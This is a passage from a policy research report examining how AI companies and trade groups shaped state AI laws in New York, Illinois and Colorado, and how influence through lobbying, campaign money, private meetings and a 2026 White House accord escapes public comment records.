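The design of the audits does not fully explain why Illinois kept them. Under SB 315, auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, which is less threatening than having an outsider judge the framework itself. New York's early draft would have had auditors check compliance with the bill's safety duties as well, which may help explain why companies found the Illinois audits easier to accept. But California's July 2025 audit proposal was also limited to checking a company's own plan, and legislators still removed it.

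Illinois gave companies less time than California would have, because California's audits would not have started until 2030. The shortage of auditors that the Consumer Technology Association had raised in New York should therefore have been easier to solve under California's timetable.

Support from OpenAI and Anthropic better explains the outcome in Illinois. NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed the bills in both New York and Illinois, but Illinois legislators could answer that two of the companies facing an audit had accepted it. Those companies also had less reason to object by 2026, because they already had to publish safety frameworks in California and would soon have to do so in New York, which left the audit as the main new burden.

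The companies may have endorsed the bill only once they expected it to pass, which would weaken this explanation. The Senate approved it by 52 votes to 5, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. A company that expects to lose a fight against a bill can gain goodwill and a say in the details by supporting it.

Pritzker's attitude also mattered. Before the signing, the law firm Akerman wrote that he had indicated he was eager to sign. In California, Wiener negotiated SB 53's final amendments with a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. Illinois legislators had less reason to give up audits to avoid a veto. The available evidence cannot separate the effect of the governor's support from that of the companies' support. Drafts from the private talks would be the best evidence of which side agreed first.

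### Colorado's AI Act never took effect

Colorado regulated how organisations use AI, whatever the size of the model. Its 2024 AI Act covered "high-risk" systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or medical care. Developers and the organisations using these systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The Act also required annual impact assessments, risk management programmes, and reports from companies to the attorney general about discrimination by their systems.

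Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but expressed "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). Attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 legislative session, and legislators later postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the Act.

The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, companies no longer have a duty of care or need to write annual impact assessments. They must still disclose their use of these tools and keep records, and the attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation. The table compares the main changes with each party's position.

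| Change | Business critics | Consumer advocates | Governor or federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the duty to prevent discrimination | Said the Act's duties would stifle innovation | EPIC criticised the loss of major protections | Polis had wanted the Act revised |
| Drop annual impact assessments | Called such assessments costly for start-ups | Same criticism | Same position |
| Drop a provision on diversity | No clear request | No clear request | The US Justice Department had challenged it |
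| Keep disclosure duties and strengthen some consumer rights | Less burdensome than the old duties | Preserved part of what advocates wanted | Polis accepted them |
| Delay the start to January 2027 | More time to prepare | Longer without protection | Polis wanted changes before the Act took effect |

Business groups gained the most from the rewrite of Colorado's AI law. The state removed the kind of impact assessment that True Ventures had opposed in its 2025 letter to the White House. But companies that wanted no special rules for AI tools used in important decisions did not succeed. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the law still applies broadly to such uses.

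Polis's own position is at least as good an explanation as business lobbying. For two years he had urged legislators to revise the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). Companies may have influenced his view, but he stated his doubts when he signed the Act, well before True Ventures wrote its letter.

Elon Musk's company xAI also challenged the law in court, and the attorney general, Phil Weiser, said he would not enforce the original Act that summer. A lawsuit can give a company leverage that a comment letter cannot, because legislators risk losing a provision entirely if they don't amend it. President Trump's order against state AI laws increased that risk.

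In *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the law firm Goodwin credits the changes to a report by a bipartisan legislative committee. It links the committee's creation to worries about overregulation, citing Trump's campaign and a European agreement to delay parts of the EU's AI Act. But the European agreement dates from May 2026, the month Colorado's legislature passed the replacement, so it can't have prompted the committee's creation. Submissions to the committee would be a better source on what business and consumer groups asked for.

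As of early December 2026, Colorado has not yet enforced either version of its AI law. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

### Which industry positions prevailed?

The table compares the current laws with four positions that companies or trade groups took. "Met" means only that the law matches the position.

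| Position | New York | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass no AI-specific law | Unmet | Unmet | Unmet, though the 2024 Act never took effect |
| Align the law with other states' | Mostly met | Met except on audits | Not a prominent request |
| Avoid compulsory audits or impact assessments | Met | Unmet | Met |
| Avoid a general duty to prevent harm | Met in 2026 | Met, since the law follows California's approach | Met |

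All three states require companies to disclose more about their AI systems, which some large developers were willing to accept by 2026. Duties to make a system safe or fair fared much worse. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models, and Colorado dropped its duty of care. A duty to prevent harm lets a court decide whether a company did enough, whereas disclosure rules leave the company to decide how to manage a risk.

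The governors' preferences are consistent with many of these differences. Hochul and Polis both pressed for lighter laws and got them, while Pritzker was willing to sign a bill with audits. But New York's legislators had removed audits six months before Hochul proposed her rewrite, so her preferences do not explain that change. The trade groups' objections are a more plausible cause, even though the same arguments failed in Illinois a year later.

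Colorado is also a test of whether industry would accept regulation of how people use AI. In their joint letter on the RAISE Act, the trade groups had asked New York for "targeted regulatory efforts focused on specific misuse of AI" instead of rules for large models. Colorado's Act did target particular uses, but businesses heavily criticized it too. The two positions are compatible, because punishing someone who misuses AI is different from requiring every employer or lender to assess its systems in advance. Colorado's Act also covered companies that use AI but don't develop it, so many of the affected businesses were different from those affected by New York's bill. Still, legislators who choose use-based rules to avoid industry opposition may face it anyway if those rules require companies to prevent harm.

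## What influence leaves no trace in comment records?

Comment files record what companies ask for in writing, usually after officials have chosen a subject. Companies also meet officials privately, hire lobbyists, fund election campaigns and help write proposals before they are published. In September 2026, six companies agreed with President Trump on AI safety commitments that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly drafted, and nobody asked the public for comments. Some comments also stay unpublished, and others do not reveal who paid for them.

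### What policy experts told interviewers

Most evidence about private influence comes from people who have watched it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, and the rest, including four in Europe, were with researchers, think tanks, advocacy groups and funders. The table shows the channels of industry influence that the experts named most often.

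| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies make their case at meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies shape research through funding, jobs and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold some facts and promote others |
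| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives' prestige or technical expertise |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape news coverage, for example by sponsoring content |

Comments barely featured, though one expert suggested that the many industry comments on the NIST framework might be a limited case of the information overload Wagner described.

The counts show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how much it changed policy. The interviewer showed the experts a list of channels, which may have prompted some answers. The team did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the people who knew most about the companies' intentions were not interviewed. Many of the experts worried about industry's influence, but most did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

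Agenda-setting is especially hard to find in comments because it happens before there is a draft to comment on. Some of the experts feared that companies' voluntary safety policies would become the template for regulation. California's SB 53 later fit that description. Transformer noted that the bill would require a few large companies to publish documents that most of them already shared, if inconsistently. If a bill starts from a company's own practice, the company doesn't need to ask for it. But legislators may also copy a practice because it works.

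Congressional hearings offer some evidence of who takes part at this stage. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people testified. She found that participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem infeasible or even un-American. However, senators chose the witnesses and may not have accepted their arguments.

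News articles are another source, though a poor one for measuring influence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) checked 100 news articles for 27 possible mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances. They marked lobbying in 40% of the 25 articles from their own collection but in 3% of the 75 from the news agency Reuters. This gap suggests that the counts depend heavily on which articles researchers choose. The team states that it did not try to measure the extent of capture.

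### Lobbying and private meetings

Federal law requires companies to report their lobbying each quarter once their spending passes a threshold. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) gives the current thresholds as $16,000 a quarter for a company's own lobbying and $3,500 for an outside firm. Of the 836 companies in that study, 185 never appeared in the Senate's lobbying data between 2008 and 2025, though their trade associations may still have lobbied for them.

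Lobbying disclosures show that lobbying on AI has grown. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI more than doubled in 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. But spending does not show what a company wanted, and it is not always a sign of opposition. Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, according to California records cited by San Francisco Public Press, and then endorsed the bill.

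Meetings leave even less evidence. Transformer reported that companies made most of their objections to SB 53 in Senator Wiener's office rather than in public. San Francisco Public Press asked for records of those contacts, but Wiener did not respond and legislative officials declined to release them. California's open records law for the legislature exempts lawmakers' correspondence. The trade groups' published letters may therefore omit most of what companies told him, including anything they said about the audits that were dropped from the bill.

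A register of meetings can add to what comment records show. One expert told Wei and colleagues that industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings on AI that senior European Commission members held in 2023. Such a register measures access but cannot show what anyone said, and another expert thought that disclosing these meetings would do only a little to curb influence.

### Campaign money and job changes

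AI investors and companies began spending heavily on elections in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to San Francisco Public Press. Meta put $65 million into two super PACs of its own. Another group supported by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against New York's RAISE Act and texted voters.

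Leading the Future also campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the Assembly, when he ran for Congress. His co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, said the group opposed Bores solely because of the AI bill. If so, the spending could affect legislators in other states the group has never written to.

The dates fit this explanation in California too. Transformer reports that Leading the Future and one of Meta's super PACs launched before legislators removed the audits from SB 53 in late August 2025. But Wiener also needed Newsom's signature, which may be why the audits were removed. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a donation followed by a friendly vote is weak evidence that the money changed the vote.

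Staff who move between government and industry take contacts and knowledge with them. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. The aide's move might explain the second seat, but so might Microsoft's importance in the industry. The experts disagreed about how much such moves mattered in early 2024, but several expected more moves once AI rules took effect, because companies would want to hire the people who had written the rules.

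### Ideas that officials drop in advance

Influence through anticipation occurs when officials abandon an idea because they expect a powerful group to fight it. The group may never comment, since there is nothing to comment on. Wei and colleagues cite Bachrach and Baratz, who argued in their classic *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that powerful groups can win by keeping a subject off the agenda.

One expert described a possible example of influence that leaves no trace in comment records. In 2023, Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support political candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. The expert said many elected officials took this to mean that the firm would oppose any regulation of general-purpose AI. An official who believed that could decide against writing a bill without speaking to the firm.

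SB 53 may be another case, since Wiener left out the liability provisions that companies had fought in SB 1047. Transformer describes the new bill as designed to avoid "spooking industry critics". A preference attainment score for SB 53 would miss any such concession made before the first version was written, because it compares that version with the final law, and neither contained the liability provisions.

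But anyone can claim that a provision is missing because legislators anticipated industry opposition, and the absence of evidence then seems to confirm the claim. Wiener may have dropped liability because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, or because a narrower bill could attract more votes. A convincing case needs an early draft containing the provision and a memo or witness to explain its removal. Researchers could also compare legislators threatened by a super PAC with similar legislators who were not, and check whether the threatened group introduced weaker bills.

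### The White House accord of September 2026

Mark Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the first draft of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before the signing. Zuckerberg discussed it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives. Huang helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

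Trump and the executives agreed to the accord over lunch on 29 September. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Representatives of Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign. According to Basu, the one-page document asks companies for four layers of checks, including outside reviews and independent board-level oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it set no penalties or deadlines.

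The public could not comment before the signing. Zuckerberg circulated the draft privately, and Trump posted the text online later that day. The process took about a week. No law required a comment period, because the accord was voluntary.

Companies have remained closely involved since then. Gold (2026) reported in October, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, that the administration's AI task force had adopted its charter. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions a planned 10-person board to oversee AI safety. Task force officials met the six companies in December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December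 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. The standards could still go out for public comment, but no request for comments was known in early December.

The reports about Zuckerberg's role are stronger evidence of influence than a match between a letter and a rule. They rely on anonymous sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico, but two news organisations gave the same account. However, it is less surprising for companies to write their own voluntary promises than to write a law that binds them. It matters more whether the accord replaced stricter rules. Basu describes it as making self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures, although the text leaves room for future laws. To show that the accord prevented regulation, a researcher would need evidence that officials had been seriously considering a binding rule.

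Successive drafts could also show why the accord includes outside audits, which many companies had opposed as a legal requirement. Zuckerberg may have included them because the accord had no penalties. But officials may have insisted on them, or OpenAI or Anthropic, which had both supported mandatory audits in Illinois, may have asked for them.

### Where else to look

Researchers can use other records to study these channels, though each has gaps.

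| Channel | Useful records | What they could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Quarterly disclosures | Who paid, how much and on which subject | The position each company took |
| Private meetings | Calendars, visitor logs, emails | Who had access, and whether a meeting preceded a change | Phone calls and social events |
| Political spending | Election finance filings | Who funded a campaign for or against a legislator | Donors to some non-profit groups |
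| Staff moves | Ethics filings, job histories | Whether an official had worked for, or later joined, an affected company | What the person did for the employer |
| Early drafting | Dated drafts and their edit histories | Who added or removed a clause | Suggestions made in conversation |

Dated drafts and emails are the most valuable of these because they support process tracing, but they are also among the hardest to get. New York's governor and legislators exchange chapter amendments privately, and the federal Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest advisers. The Act does cover agencies such as the Commerce Department, so their copies of a draft may be easier to obtain.

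### Unpublished comments and undisclosed funding

Tran and colleagues had to request 146 comments under the Freedom of Information Act, about 1% of those they collected. Leaving these out would hardly have changed the study's averages. A missing comment could matter much more in a study of a single docket, where one detailed company letter might explain a change. Researchers can check for missing letters by comparing an agency's count of submissions with the files it has published, and can then request the rest.

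A larger gap in the study is that Tran and colleagues kept only dockets with a government response, which excluded consultations that officials abandoned. Someone looking for proposals that industry had stopped would need to start with those consultations.

Published comments can also hide a financial interest. Federal agencies do not generally require commenters to name their funders, so a think tank that receives most of its money from AI companies can file as an independent organisation. Tran and colleagues sorted organisations by their main activity, not their funding. Some of the civil society groups in their results may therefore have received industry money, though the study does not show how many.

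Tax returns, company grant lists and the funding statements in research papers can show that a company paid some commenters before their comments appeared, but not that the money changed their opinions. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry can instead support people who "genuinely have ideological commitments" that match its own. These commenters are sincere, but the company's money may still help their opinions reach officials more often than others do.

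### Mass campaigns and comments written by AI

Tran and colleagues removed identical and nearly identical letters because earlier research had found that mass campaigns have little measurable influence on final rules. This prevents one template from dominating a count of evidence, but it also discards information about which groups could mobilise supporters. The files also rarely show who organised or paid for a campaign.

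Some campaigns use the names of people who never agreed to take part. In 2021 New York's attorney general reported that broadband companies had funded a campaign that sent the Federal Communications Commission about 8.5 million fake comments on internet regulation. Investigators traced the money through emails and invoices that were not in any public docket. For AI consultations, invoices from campaign contractors could identify a sponsor, and researchers could ask a sample of the named commenters whether they had written or approved the comments.

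AI makes campaigns harder to recognise. An organiser can ask a language model to write thousands of letters that make the same argument in different words, and software that looks for near-duplicates may count each one as a separate opinion. Tran and colleagues' rule of excluding comments under two pages would not help much either, because a model can easily write longer ones.

Discarding every comment that a model helped to write would be a mistake, because a nurse who uses a chatbot to turn her notes into a formal letter is still giving her own opinion. But her letter may also pick up the model's leanings, and most of the models that Spangher and colleagues tested leaned closest to the views of government or industry. If many citizens use such models without checking the results, researchers could mistake the models' leanings for public support for industry.

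Submission times, network addresses and account records could help identify letters from a single source, although agencies have good reason to keep some of this private. An agency could give researchers a version of the records without names, or run the check itself and publish the number of suspicious groups of letters. Even then, a hundred letters from one network address might come from a lobbying firm or from unrelated people using a public library.
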